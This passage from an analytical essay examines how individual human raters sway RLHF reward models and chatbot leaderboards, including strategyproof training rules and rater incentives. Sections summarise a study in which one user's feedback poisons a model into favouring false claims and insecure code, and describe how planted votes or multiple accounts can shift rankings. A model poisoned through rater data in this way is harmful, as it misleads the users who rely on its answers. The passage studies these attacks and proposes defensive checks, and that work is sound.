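Each person made an average of 18 comparisons in PRISM and 65 in Community Alignment. Both averages are close to the medians, which suggests that no small group made most of the comparisons. The public files of HH-RLHF don't link comparisons to individual annotators, so outsiders can't calculate anyone's share.

Volunteers contribute less evenly. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people compare 3D models made by AI. By May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes, with a mean of 15.2 each and a median of 8. Only 3.7% of users had cast more than 50 votes, which the paper takes as evidence that "super voters" do not dominate. But that percentage doesn't measure their share of the votes. Based on the published figures, those 300 or so users must have cast at least 12% of the votes and could have cast almost two thirds.

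Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes attached to posts, has a known concentration. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings. Nobody has shown that feedback on chatbots has the same distribution, but the figure is useful for working out what such a concentration would mean. If s is each rater's share of all the ratings, a common measure of the effective number of raters is

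1 / Σ s²

If 10,000 raters contribute equally, the effective number of raters is 10,000. If 2,000 of them supply 80% of the ratings and the other 8,000 supply 20%, with equal shares inside each group, the effective number is about 3,100. Each rater in the smaller group then has 16 times the weight of each rater in the larger one. The effective number would be lower still if a few of the 2,000 supplied most of that group's ratings.

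### Three raters out of ten thousand

A rater's influence on how a chatbot answers medical questions depends on how many other people rated medical questions. Suppose 10,000 raters each judge 30 comparisons, for a total of 300,000, and one comparison in 100,000 concerns whether a certain epilepsy drug is safe during breastfeeding. Then only three comparisons address that question, and they were almost certainly judged by three different people.

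If two of the three raters favour cautious answers and one favours reassuring ones, a score fitted to these ratings alone is higher for cautious answers by ln 2, or 0.69. If one of those two raters switches, the score is higher for reassuring answers by the same amount. The chatbot from the first section starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often and trains with τ = 0.1, so the switch changes its share of cautious answers from 99.9% to 0.1%. With 1,001 raters, one switched vote moved the corresponding share from 88.3% to 87.9%.

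Each of these three raters is decisive half the time if the other two are equally likely to favour either kind. As the earlier calculation showed, careful reading can be worth the effort in a pool that small. But the raters can't tell from the screen that only two other people will see the subject, so they have every reason to read as carelessly as they would in a pool of ten thousand.

A real reward model fits three ratings together with ratings of similar prompts, perhaps about other drugs or about caution in general, so the number of people who effectively share the decision is somewhere between three and 10,000.

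Public datasets have little data in many areas. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons in Nvidia's dataset, or about 170. Termignon and colleagues counted 234 prompts in Portuguese on compar:IA, fewer than in Latin. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that developer and AI topics account for 30% of the prompts in data from LMArena, the best-known public comparison site, leaving fewer for other topics. Votes are also divided among many chatbots. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,293 French votes from compar:IA that picked a winner, an average of about 21 for each possible pair of the 116 chatbots with at least 100 comparisons.

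Even a hundred people can be too few for a stable result. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked 21 chatbots by their ratings. The order of the top ten varied widely between draws. In another test, they took random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, found the chatbot each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that the whole sample liked less. These results measure the effect of changing the whole panel, which is larger than the effect of changing one person. But they show that the result for a topic with a few dozen raters depends heavily on who those raters are.

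### Two votes out of 57,477

Public leaderboards give the most precise measurements of how much a few votes matter. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fits Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' votes and ranks chatbots by score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses an LMArena release with about 140,000 votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues used an older release with 57,477 votes and asked how few they would have to remove to change the leader.

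Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two chatbots' scores, remove the votes that contribute most, and refit the scores to see whether the order has changed. They estimate because testing every combination of votes would take far too long. The refit is exact, so every reversal they report is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

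| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4. In those votes, one of the two had lost to the chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five.

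The Bradley–Terry formula explains why upsets matter so much. If the other scores stay fixed, one comparison moves a chatbot's score by approximately

(result − predicted chance of winning) / Σ p(1 − p)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the predicted chance of winning each comparison, and the sum runs over all the chatbot's comparisons. Against an opponent it should beat 95% of the time, a loss counts for 0.95 and a win for only 0.05. One upset therefore does as much damage as 19 expected wins can repair.

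Suppose a leader has taken part in 5,000 comparisons, and p(1 − p) averages 0.2. The sum is then 1,000, and removing two such losses raises the leader's score by 0.0019. If that changes the order, the two chatbots were so close that the better one would win about 50.05% of their direct contests. Someone choosing between them would therefore lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one, though a company that advertises first place may still care a great deal about those two votes.

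The two votes are also the most damaging that Huang and colleagues could find using the complete record. A visitor who votes without that record can't identify the most damaging votes, and most single votes would leave the order unchanged. The test shows that the vote was nearly tied, but it doesn't measure the chance that a particular voter would be decisive.

MT-bench needed the largest share of removals, 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions make it more robust. They may be right, but MT-bench compares only six chatbots, which leaves more room for a clear leader, and they also find that robustness depends on the gap in scores. The basketball ranking was more fragile than most of the chatbot rankings, and careless voting can't explain that because NBA results don't depend on votes.

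Adding votes can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Rui Min and co-authors that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. They also cite a study of apathetic voters in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two chatbots by up to five places. Apathetic votes may be common. *Who Defines "Best"?* reports that users picked a winner 79% of the time for one group of prompts where the answers often hardly differed.

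### One user and a chatbot that serves everyone

A leaderboard ranks finished chatbots, but feedback from users can also change the chatbot itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one user who repeatedly gives feedback favouring a false claim. They mixed this feedback with ordinary ratings, trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and tested the model on new questions.

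In the main experiment, this user gave 200 of the 2,000 ratings, which supported a false statement about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between the false statement and the correct one, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and between 51% and 65% afterwards. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test alone would have missed the change.

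For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. Adding more ordinary ratings gave little protection. When 100 of the user's ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of misleading ratings matters more than their proportion. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract these ratings because it concerns other subjects. The invented animal is an extreme case of the epilepsy example, since nobody else had rated an answer about it.

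The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 ratings out of 2,000, the user could get insecure code into 60% of the model's solutions to a coding task, but the invented animal and the false news didn't appear in its open-ended answers, even when the user supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings came from the user, 16% of the model's answers contained the false content. Under direct preference optimisation, a common training method that skips the separate reward model, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. They call these effects comparable to the main results, but the multiple-choice figure is far smaller than in the main results.

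So the experiment shows that one person can have more than a negligible influence even when the total number of ratings is large, at least for small models and forced choices. It didn't measure one user's influence on a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter feedback, give it little weight or limit how much each user contributes. Two hundred ratings are also a lot for one volunteer, though the average HH-RLHF annotator supplied seven times as many.

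### When raters act as a group

Most guarantees for large pools assume that only one person deviates, but a group can be influential even if no single member is.

Suppose 10,000 people vote independently between A and B, with opinion evenly split. A's lead varies around zero with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 votes. A group of b further voters who all vote the same way decides the result whenever the others' lead is smaller than b. For a small group, the chance of that is about

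√(2/π) × b/√n, or 0.8 × b/√n

With b = 1, this is the formula for a single decisive vote.

| Size of group | Others split evenly | Others lean 55 to 45 | Lean unknown, anywhere from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 8% | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 68% | practically 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | about 50% | 50% |

When opinion is evenly split, a group making up 1% of the pool can decide the result most of the time. In a pool of a million, 0.1% is enough to do the same. A clear majority protects against small groups at every pool size, but a group can still decide the result if it has as many votes as the majority's lead.

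Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proved that the same pattern holds for many common voting rules with three or more options, including the Borda count. He studied the chance that some group of at most B voters could get a result they all prefer by misreporting. If voters decide independently and the conditions are as favourable to the group as his model allows, this chance is of order

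min(B/√n, 1)

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. Until the group reaches a size of about √n, each additional member adds roughly 1/√n to the chance. For 1.7 million votes, √n is about 1,300, so it is not surprising that a few hundred planted votes could matter near the top of Chatbot Arena.

Xia also considers the harder task of making the option with the lowest score win. With m options, the chance that this is possible is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1) under the Borda count and most similar rules. If B is a tenth of √n and there are three options, that is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 for changing the winner, leaving constants aside. A small group can therefore tip a close contest far more easily than it can promote an answer that nearly everyone dislikes. If someone can alter a fixed share of the votes after seeing them, however small the share, neither chance falls as the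 pool grows.

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens similarly for groups. One rater can gain at most e^ε − 1 by lying, but for a group of b raters the limit is e^(bε) − 1. With ε = 0.01 and 100 raters, the limit is about 1.72. The best possible outcome is worth only 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out any possible gain.

In a majority vote between two answers, honest voting is the best strategy for a like-minded group as well as for a single rater, so coordination distorts the vote mainly by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed away or voted differently. A group can do this without intending to manipulate the result. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through a French digital skills programme. If one in six of them voted once, they would add as many votes as the site had collected since 2024, and students who had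 just had the same lesson might well vote alike. Groups that collude to collect payments pose a different problem, which depends on how the company compares their reports.

### One person with many accounts

Suppose A gets 60 votes and B gets 40 under an anonymous rule, which only counts votes. The votes may come from 100 people, or from 41 people of whom one has 60 accounts. The counts are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same result. A person with 60 accounts therefore has as much influence as a group of 60 people, without having to persuade anyone.

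Whether this is worth doing depends on the stake and the price of an account. If there are 10,000 other votes and their lean is unknown, each account adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of deciding the result. Someone with ten dollars at stake gains half a cent per account and probably won't bother. A company that values first place at $100,000 gains $50 per account, and this gain stays about the same for each added account up to roughly 2,000.

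An anonymous rule that counts votes has to rely on something outside the rule to keep people from voting twice. Suppose a rule for choosing between two answers, A and B, is immune, meaning that a second vote from the same person never helps their side, and suppose that extra votes never hurt it either. Then a second vote for A can't change the result, and neither can a third. The result can depend only on whether each answer has at least one supporter, so the rule must treat 9,999 votes against 1 the same as 1 against 9,999.

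The usual remedies conflict with easy participation and privacy. Visitors to compar:IA need no account, and the site keeps only short-term session identifiers. Termignon and colleagues chose this to attract people who know little about AI, and accept that it limits what they can record about voters. As a result, they can't reliably tell a returning visitor from a new one. Huang and colleagues list defences that other researchers have proposed, including logins, limits on the rate of voting and software that detects suspicious votes. A limit on votes per account restrains one very active rater but does little against someone who can open more accounts. Preventing that requires making accounts harder to open, for example by asking for proof of identity.

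### What a data collector could measure

It is reasonable to assume that one rater has negligible influence when many people have rated the same kind of prompt, each has supplied a small share of the ratings, and they act independently. The assumption fails on rare topics, in pools with a few dominant raters, in near ties where only the order matters, and when raters coordinate or one person uses many accounts. A developer can check most of these conditions with data it already has.

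The easiest check is to sort the prompts by topic and language and compute the effective number of raters in each category. This requires an identifier for each rater but not a name. A very active rater is easy to spot, because someone who supplies 10% of the ratings in a category keeps the effective number below 100, however many others take part.

The next step is to remove one rater at a time, fit the reward model again and count how often its preferred answer changes on a fixed set of test questions. Fitting a large model thousands of times would take a lot of computing, so a developer could start with the most active raters and a random sample of the rest. The developer should also fit the model several times on the full data with different random starting points, since some answers will change for that reason alone. The test takes much less computing for a leaderboard. Huang and colleagues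 checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, and adding up the estimated effects of each person's votes would extend their check to individual voters.

To find out what a determined newcomer could do, a developer would have to add ratings rather than remove raters. It could add 10, 100 and then 1,000 ratings in favour of a harmless invented fact to a private copy of the data, train a chatbot on each version and see when it starts to repeat the fact. Repeating the test with more ordinary ratings would show whether a larger pool weakens the effect or, as in the experiment with false news, leaves most of it intact.

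Multiple accounts are harder to count because a dishonest rater falsifies the identifiers. A developer can look for accounts that agree with each other much more often than their ratings of other prompts would predict. This search will also flag honest people who share unusual tastes, so a developer can use it to choose accounts to investigate, but a match doesn't by itself justify removing them.

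## What can a training rule promise when raters want different things?

When few people rate a topic, or one person supplies many of the ratings, the gain from lying may no longer be small. A developer could look for a training rule under which even an influential rater does best by being honest. Several such rules exist, and most work by ignoring how strongly people feel.

This is harmful when most raters have a mild preference and the rest have a strong opposite one. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would pay $1 for a concise answer and 80 cents for a detailed one, while the other 40 would pay $1 for a detailed answer and nothing for a concise one. Concise answers are worth an average of 60 cents per rater and detailed answers 88 cents, so a developer who adds up honest reports will train the chatbot to give detailed answers. But the 60 raters who prefer concise answers can get them by claiming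 that detailed answers are worthless to them.

### How one rater can spoil the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Kleine Buening, Gan, Mandal and Kwiatkowska presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, studies this problem for raters who compare answers. An answer has d measurable features, such as its length or accuracy, and each of k raters gives each feature a private weight. The answer's value to a rater is

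weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight d × feature d

Each rater compares n pairs of answers, and an honest rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. A dishonest rater makes up false weights and answers as if they were true. The developer wants the chatbot whose answers have the highest average value to the raters.

One obvious method estimates each rater's weights separately, adds up the resulting values and picks the answers with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single rater who lies can ruin the result. Suppose there are 101 raters and three features (accuracy, warmth and semicolons). A hundred raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.01 each. The last rater cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1, so nobody cares about semicolons.

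| | Accuracy | Warmth | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9.9990 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 9.9995 |

If everyone is honest, A has a total value of 9.999 and B has 0.1, so the developer picks A. If the last rater instead claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 9.9995, slightly more than A, and the developer picks B. The liar gains 0.1, but the total value to all raters falls by 99%.

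The rater has to lie about semicolons because B contains so little warmth that even the largest weight the method allows, 1, gives it a warmth value of only 0.1. The example also relies on the other raters having weak preferences. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1, A would be worth about 1,000 and the lie would fail. One rater can outweigh a hundred here because the method lets people report different strengths of preference and treats those reports as true.

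Maximising the welfare of the worst-off rater doesn't prevent lying either. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and Ben gives accuracy and warmth a weight of 0.5 each. One answer scores 0.5 on both accuracy and warmth, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater. Another scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to Ann and 0.375 to Ben. The developer should pick the first answer. But if Ann claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, the first answer appears to be worth 0 to her, and the developer picks the second to protect her.

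### What exact strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, it can therefore achieve just 1% of the possible welfare, no matter how many comparisons they provide.

The proof treats each possible answer as a separate feature, so a rater's weights can express any ranking of the answers. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, with raters as voters and answers as options. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

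A rule that lets one rater dictate the answer and a rule that can pick only two answers can both go badly wrong. Suppose there are k raters. The dictator values X at 1 and Y at just under 1, while everyone else values X at 0 and Y at 1. The dictator gets X, which has a total value of 1, although Y has a total value of almost k. The two-answer rule fails when all the raters agree that both answers are nearly worthless.

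A rule could also use chance. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule with chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such a lottery can still choose badly. In their example, each of k raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater, and all of them share the same second choice, worth just under 1. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The second choice has a total value of almost k, but any dictator picks their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1. The two-option rules might include the shared second choice, but the proof allows so many possible second choices that the lottery must give at least one of them almost no chance.

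With k raters, no lottery can guarantee more than 1/k of the total value of the best compromise. A random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn rater, guarantees that share if no answer has a negative value to anyone. Each rater has a 1/k chance of being drawn, and then gets an answer they like at least as much as the compromise. Summed over all raters, the expected value is at least 1/k of the compromise's total value.

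### Taking the median of separate reward models

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values a chatbot can achieve form a box, so the developer can change any feature without affecting the others. For example, the chatbot's answers could become warmer without becoming longer or less accurate. This assumption won't hold for features such as brevity and thoroughness.

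Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate).

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median of each weight across raters. Repeat this for all possible picks, which gives a set of plausible medians.
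4. Score each possible policy by its lowest value under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part, and it guards against policies that look good only because of estimation error.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the developer could observe the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be optimal. Because of the box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. A rater who wants more of a feature therefore cares only whether its median weight is positive. As with the ordinary median, this rater cannot turn a negative median positive by lying. With an odd number of raters, the method is equivalent to a majority vote on each feature. In the semicolon example, the median weight on semicolons stays at zero whatever the liar reports.

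In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and estimation error can change the median in ways that reward a lie. The first of the paper's two main results limits this reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most

κ × √(d/n)

Here κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible policies. Raters can't influence κ, because it depends on which answers they compare, not on which they choose. If a feature differs between the two answers in only one of every hundred pairs, κ can be about ten times as large, and the rater needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

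The number of raters appears in this bound only inside the logarithm, so adding raters weakens the guarantee very slightly. With the same coverage, a rater in a pool of three has almost the same guarantee as one in a pool of a million. The method therefore relies on learning each rater's reported preferences well, not on any rater having negligible influence.

The second result limits the loss of welfare compared with the best policy. Ignoring coverage as well, the loss is at most

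√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term arises because the method uses the median, while the best policy depends on the average. The second comes from estimation error. The bound holds whether raters are honest or follow any strategy that is never worse than the alternatives.

With 10 features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32. Each rater would have to make ten million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The next table uses the rater counts from the earlier comparison of datasets and again assumes 10 features.

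| Pool | Raters | Comparisons each | √(d/n) | √(d/k) | k × √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 1,473 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 9.5 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 1,088 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1,392 |
| Hypothetical | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

If every feature runs from −1 to 1 and the weight vector has length at most 1, no policy can lose more than about 6.3. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for the three real datasets. It is also lower when a fixed number of comparisons comes from few raters rather than many. A developer with 250,000 comparisons would get the lowest bound from about 13 raters who each made about 19,000.

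The method may perform much better than its bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that no method can have a worst-case loss below the order of √(d/n), which falls to 0.1 at 1,000 comparisons per rater. The number of comparisons each rater must actually make to reach that loss is between a thousand and ten million. The extra factor of k comes from taking medians over whole regions, and it remains in the bound even when all raters want the same thing.

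The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as more raters join, as it does when opinions are spread symmetrically. In the example of concise and detailed answers, 60% of raters prefer concise answers by 20 cents and 40% prefer detailed ones by $1. The median rater prefers concise answers by 20 cents, but the average preference is 28 cents in favour of detailed ones. A million raters with the same split would have the same median and average, so the chatbot would still give the less valuable answers.

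### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of features, but they leave out estimation and study which rules would be strategyproof if people could report their weights directly. In their model, a deployed chatbot repeatedly chooses between two candidate answers. For each question, the rule depends only on which answer each rater would prefer. It can assign any probability to the first answer based on these votes, as long as an extra vote for that answer never lowers its probability and a unanimous vote always wins. Majority vote meets these conditions, as does giving each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes.

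Every rule of this type is strategyproof. A rater's total welfare is a sum over questions, and a vote on one question affects only that question's term. An honest vote maximises that term, so voting honestly on every question maximises the sum. Like the median method, these rules avoid the 1/k result because they decide separate matters separately. In the compromise example, by contrast, the developer had to choose one answer from a long list, so a vote against the compromise could help a rater's favourite.

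If the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its share of the raters' votes, the rule is a random dictatorship, in which one rater is drawn at random and that rater's vote decides the answer. Raters may have unequal chances of being drawn, but the developer has to fix those chances in advance. If the developer gave more weight to raters who agree with their colleagues, raters would again have a reason to lie.

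A literal random dictatorship would require a separate chatbot for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one chatbot with a single set of weights can normally replace them all by sometimes giving one answer and sometimes another, without changing any rater's expected welfare. One exception is when the raters are unanimous, because the chatbot then has to answer with certainty, which it can only approach as its weights grow without limit.

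Random dictatorship guarantees 1/k of the best possible welfare when values start from zero, but Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such guarantee because they measure welfare as the improvement over picking answers with a coin. In the example of the 60 and the 40, a coin yields 74 cents on average, the best policy 88 cents and a random dictatorship 71 cents. The dictatorship achieves 81% of the best result when measured from zero, but it yields 3 cents less than the coin.

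The loss depends on how far individual raters' weights are from the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed it for choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, using data from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators for the chatbot answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, and it lost less in datasets with larger average majorities. Their worst case, in which a small group with very strong preferences opposes a nearly indifferent majority, didn't arise in these data. For the chatbot answers, though, the random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

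They also describe a policy that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. It gives extra weight to the preferences of people who would otherwise fall below that minimum. They don't claim that this policy is strategyproof, and it may give raters a reason to exaggerate how badly off they would be.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* takes another route.

The 2025 paper sets only a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting, and assumes that each group cares only about how often the chatbot gives its favourite answer. Under that assumption, no group does better by naming a false favourite. But the assumption rules out compromise, because it gives no value to a group's second choice, even one the group likes almost as much as its favourite.

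### When ordinary training works like a random dictatorship

Ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this can have the same effect as drawing a random rater for each question. When the fit is as good as possible, every feature satisfies

average of (feature difference × model's chance of choosing the first answer) = average of (feature difference × share of raters who chose it)

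Both averages are taken over all the questions. Since raters' welfare depends only on these feature averages, the trained model gives each rater the same expected welfare as a procedure that picks one of the people who labelled a question and copies that person's choice. The model may still differ from the procedure on individual questions.

The result holds only if the questions in training have the same mix as those in use and the chatbot chooses between answers with the fitted model's probabilities. Two more conditions make the procedure a true random dictatorship. Raters must always choose the answer they prefer, without the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, and each rater's share of the labels must be the same on every question. If the shares vary, the rule is still strategyproof, but different people have more say on different questions.

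This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reward models rank answers by a Borda count, which rewards lying, but the two cases differ in how the chatbot uses the scores. In the earlier Borda example, the third rater moved B from second place to last. Suppose that A, B, C and D are worth $3, $2, $1 and $0 to this rater.

| | Honest ranking | False ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot always gives the top-scored answer | $2.00 | $3.00 |
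| Chatbot chooses within random pairs, using the fitted probabilities | $2.22 | $2.06 |

In the first row, the lie makes A the winner. In the second, the chatbot gives each answer as often as that answer won comparisons, so each false choice makes a worse answer more common. Developers usually train a chatbot to favour high-scoring answers much more strongly than the raters did, as with the τ of 0.1 in the first section. This makes the chatbot behave more like the one in the first row, which can give raters a reason to lie again.

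Real raters are also inconsistent, which breaks another condition and lets them gain influence by answering more consistently than they honestly would, as described earlier. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater always gains a little more by exaggerating further. In the example of the 60 and the 40, with a dollar counted as one point of score, honest raters choose the concise answer 44% of the time. If everyone exaggerates as far as possible, each rater always chooses their preferred type and the share rises to 60%, the same as under a random dictatorship.

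### Making groups pay for their influence

A developer who wants to use the strength of raters' preferences can charge them for the strength they report. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share a chatbot and the cost of training it. Each group reports its size and a complete reward model. The provider maximises the total reported value to all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

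Sun and colleagues show that without payments, honesty is almost never a group's best strategy. A group that sees at least some value in every answer but likes some more than others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. The penalty keeps every answer possible, so even a small change in the reported values shifts the chatbot towards answers the group prefers. A group whose least favourite answer is already worth zero to it can't tell this lie, but they prove that it has another profitable one under conditions they consider very likely. Honesty is safe for a group that values all answers equally, because nothing it reports can help or hurt it.

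Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments described earlier, under which each participant pays for the cost their report imposes on others. In a simplified example with no penalty, the 60 and the 40 each report as one group. If both groups are honest, the chatbot gives detailed answers, and the 60 pay nothing because the 40 would have received detailed answers even without the 60's report. If the 60 claim that detailed answers are worthless to them, they get concise answers, which are worth $12 more to them in total. But the 40 lose $40, which the 60 have to pay, so lying leaves the 60 $28 worse off.

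Sun and colleagues prove that with such payments, no group can do better than to report its preferences and size honestly, whatever the others report. Under some conditions, no essentially different payments would work. The guarantee still holds approximately when the reported reward models contain small errors.

The payments protect much less against many small raters than against a few large groups. Suppose the 60 raters report separately and all of them lie. Concise answers now have a reported total of $60 and detailed answers $40. Without any one liar, concise answers would still be ahead, $59 to $40, so no individual changed the outcome and nobody pays anything. No individual would gain by going back to honesty either. The same lie cost the raters $40 when they reported as a group, but they pay nothing when they report separately because each has negligible influence.

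Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that payment schemes are often impractical, and they designed their median method to work without payments. Hospitals that already share the cost of a chatbot could adjust their shares, but hired raters expect the company to pay them.

The same example shows what each rule gives up when a strong minority faces a mild majority.

| Rule | Share of concise answers | Average value to a rater | Can one rater gain by lying? |
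|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported total, all honest | 0% | $0.88 | Yes, in some situations |
| The same, with payments | 0% | $0.88 | No |
| Pooled comparisons by inconsistent but honest raters | 44% | $0.76 | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | $0.71 | No |
| Majority vote, or the median with unlimited data | 100% | $0.60 | No |

The last two rows won't always rank in this order. If the 60 had the stronger preferences, a majority vote would give the best possible result and a random dictatorship would not.

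### Why large pools seem to promise more

In the worst case, an exactly strategyproof rule can achieve only one ten-thousandth of the possible welfare in a pool of 10,000 raters. Theorems about large pools suggest that raters gain little by lying in a pool of that size. These results are compatible because exact strategyproofness requires that lying never benefit a rater in any situation, while strategyproofness in the large only requires the average gain from lying to become small as the pool grows.

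A rule that lets raters gain slightly by lying can produce much higher average welfare than one that lets them gain nothing. In the compromise example with 10,000 raters, suppose the shared second choice is worth 0.9 to each rater. The raters score every answer from 0 to 1, and the developer picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(0.005 × its total score), as in the differentially private vote described earlier. The compromise has a total score of 9,000 and each rater's favourite has a total of 1, so the compromise wins almost every time. The average welfare is 0.9, compared with about 0.0001 under a random dictatorship. The drawback is that a rater might in some situations gain up to about 0.01 by lying.

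As with averages, many small lies can together change the result. Suppose 6,000 raters mildly prefer concise answers and 4,000 strongly prefer detailed ones, with the same values as before. The private rule picks detailed answers if everyone is honest, but concise ones if all 6,000 score detailed answers at zero. A majority vote avoids this kind of manipulation, but it picks concise answers even when everyone is honest.

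The results also differ in what a rater can report. The semicolon lie worked because the developer estimated a full set of weights for each rater and accepted the strength of those weights as genuine. If the developer pools the comparisons, the liar controls only one label in 101 on each pair. The hundred raters who care slightly about accuracy choose A over B about 52.5% of the time. If the last rater switches from honest answers to always choosing the semicolons, A's overall share falls from 52.4% to 52.0%. Pooling keeps one rater's influence small, but it also makes the hundred raters' preference for A look weak.

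The lie also takes a lot of knowledge. The rater has to know that nobody else cares about semicolons and that semicolons happen to accompany warmth, and then has to choose accordingly in many comparisons. A hired rater is unlikely to manage this, as with the lie under a Borda count, but a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products might, especially if it supplies many of the ratings.

The median method could in principle protect against such a company even in a small pool, as long as the company rates under a single identity and submits enough comparisons for the developer to estimate its reported weights. Rare topics remain difficult because they have too few raters for the theorems about large pools to apply, and each rater sees too few comparisons on the topic for the median's guarantee to hold.

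## How are people who rate AI outputs paid and checked?

None of these training rules gives a rater a reason to read the answers carefully, so developers have to find one elsewhere. That reason differs between hired raters, users who click a button, and members of the public invited to help shape a chatbot.

### What moves each kind of rater

For hired raters, payment usually outweighs every other term in the payoff equation from the first section. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe preference labels as the work of paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. A full-time rater on $16 an hour earns $2,560 in four weeks. If losing the job would cost her that much, a one-in-a-thousand risk of dismissal is an expected loss of $2.56. Her influence on the result was worth at most 25 cents with ten dollars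 at stake in a pool of 1,001 raters. She therefore has good reason to meet the company's checks but little reason to do anything beyond them.

Companies may not check raters' work much. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* says the current system relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. It quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for this work. The user said some people there had "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about losing their access and pay.

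For users who press a thumbs-up button, the main reward is the pleasure of expressing an opinion. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses these clicks in training, so they have some influence, but a user can't tell how much.

Organizers of an invited panel tell its members in advance that their answers will count. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on principles that had drawn broad support. The promise adds little financial incentive, since in a panel of that size whose leanings are unknown, someone with ten dollars at stake gains about 5 cents on average from an honest vote. But it does tell members that their answers can affect the outcome, and in the Tucson experiment people seemed to treat a vote as real even when it had only a 20% chance of being binding.

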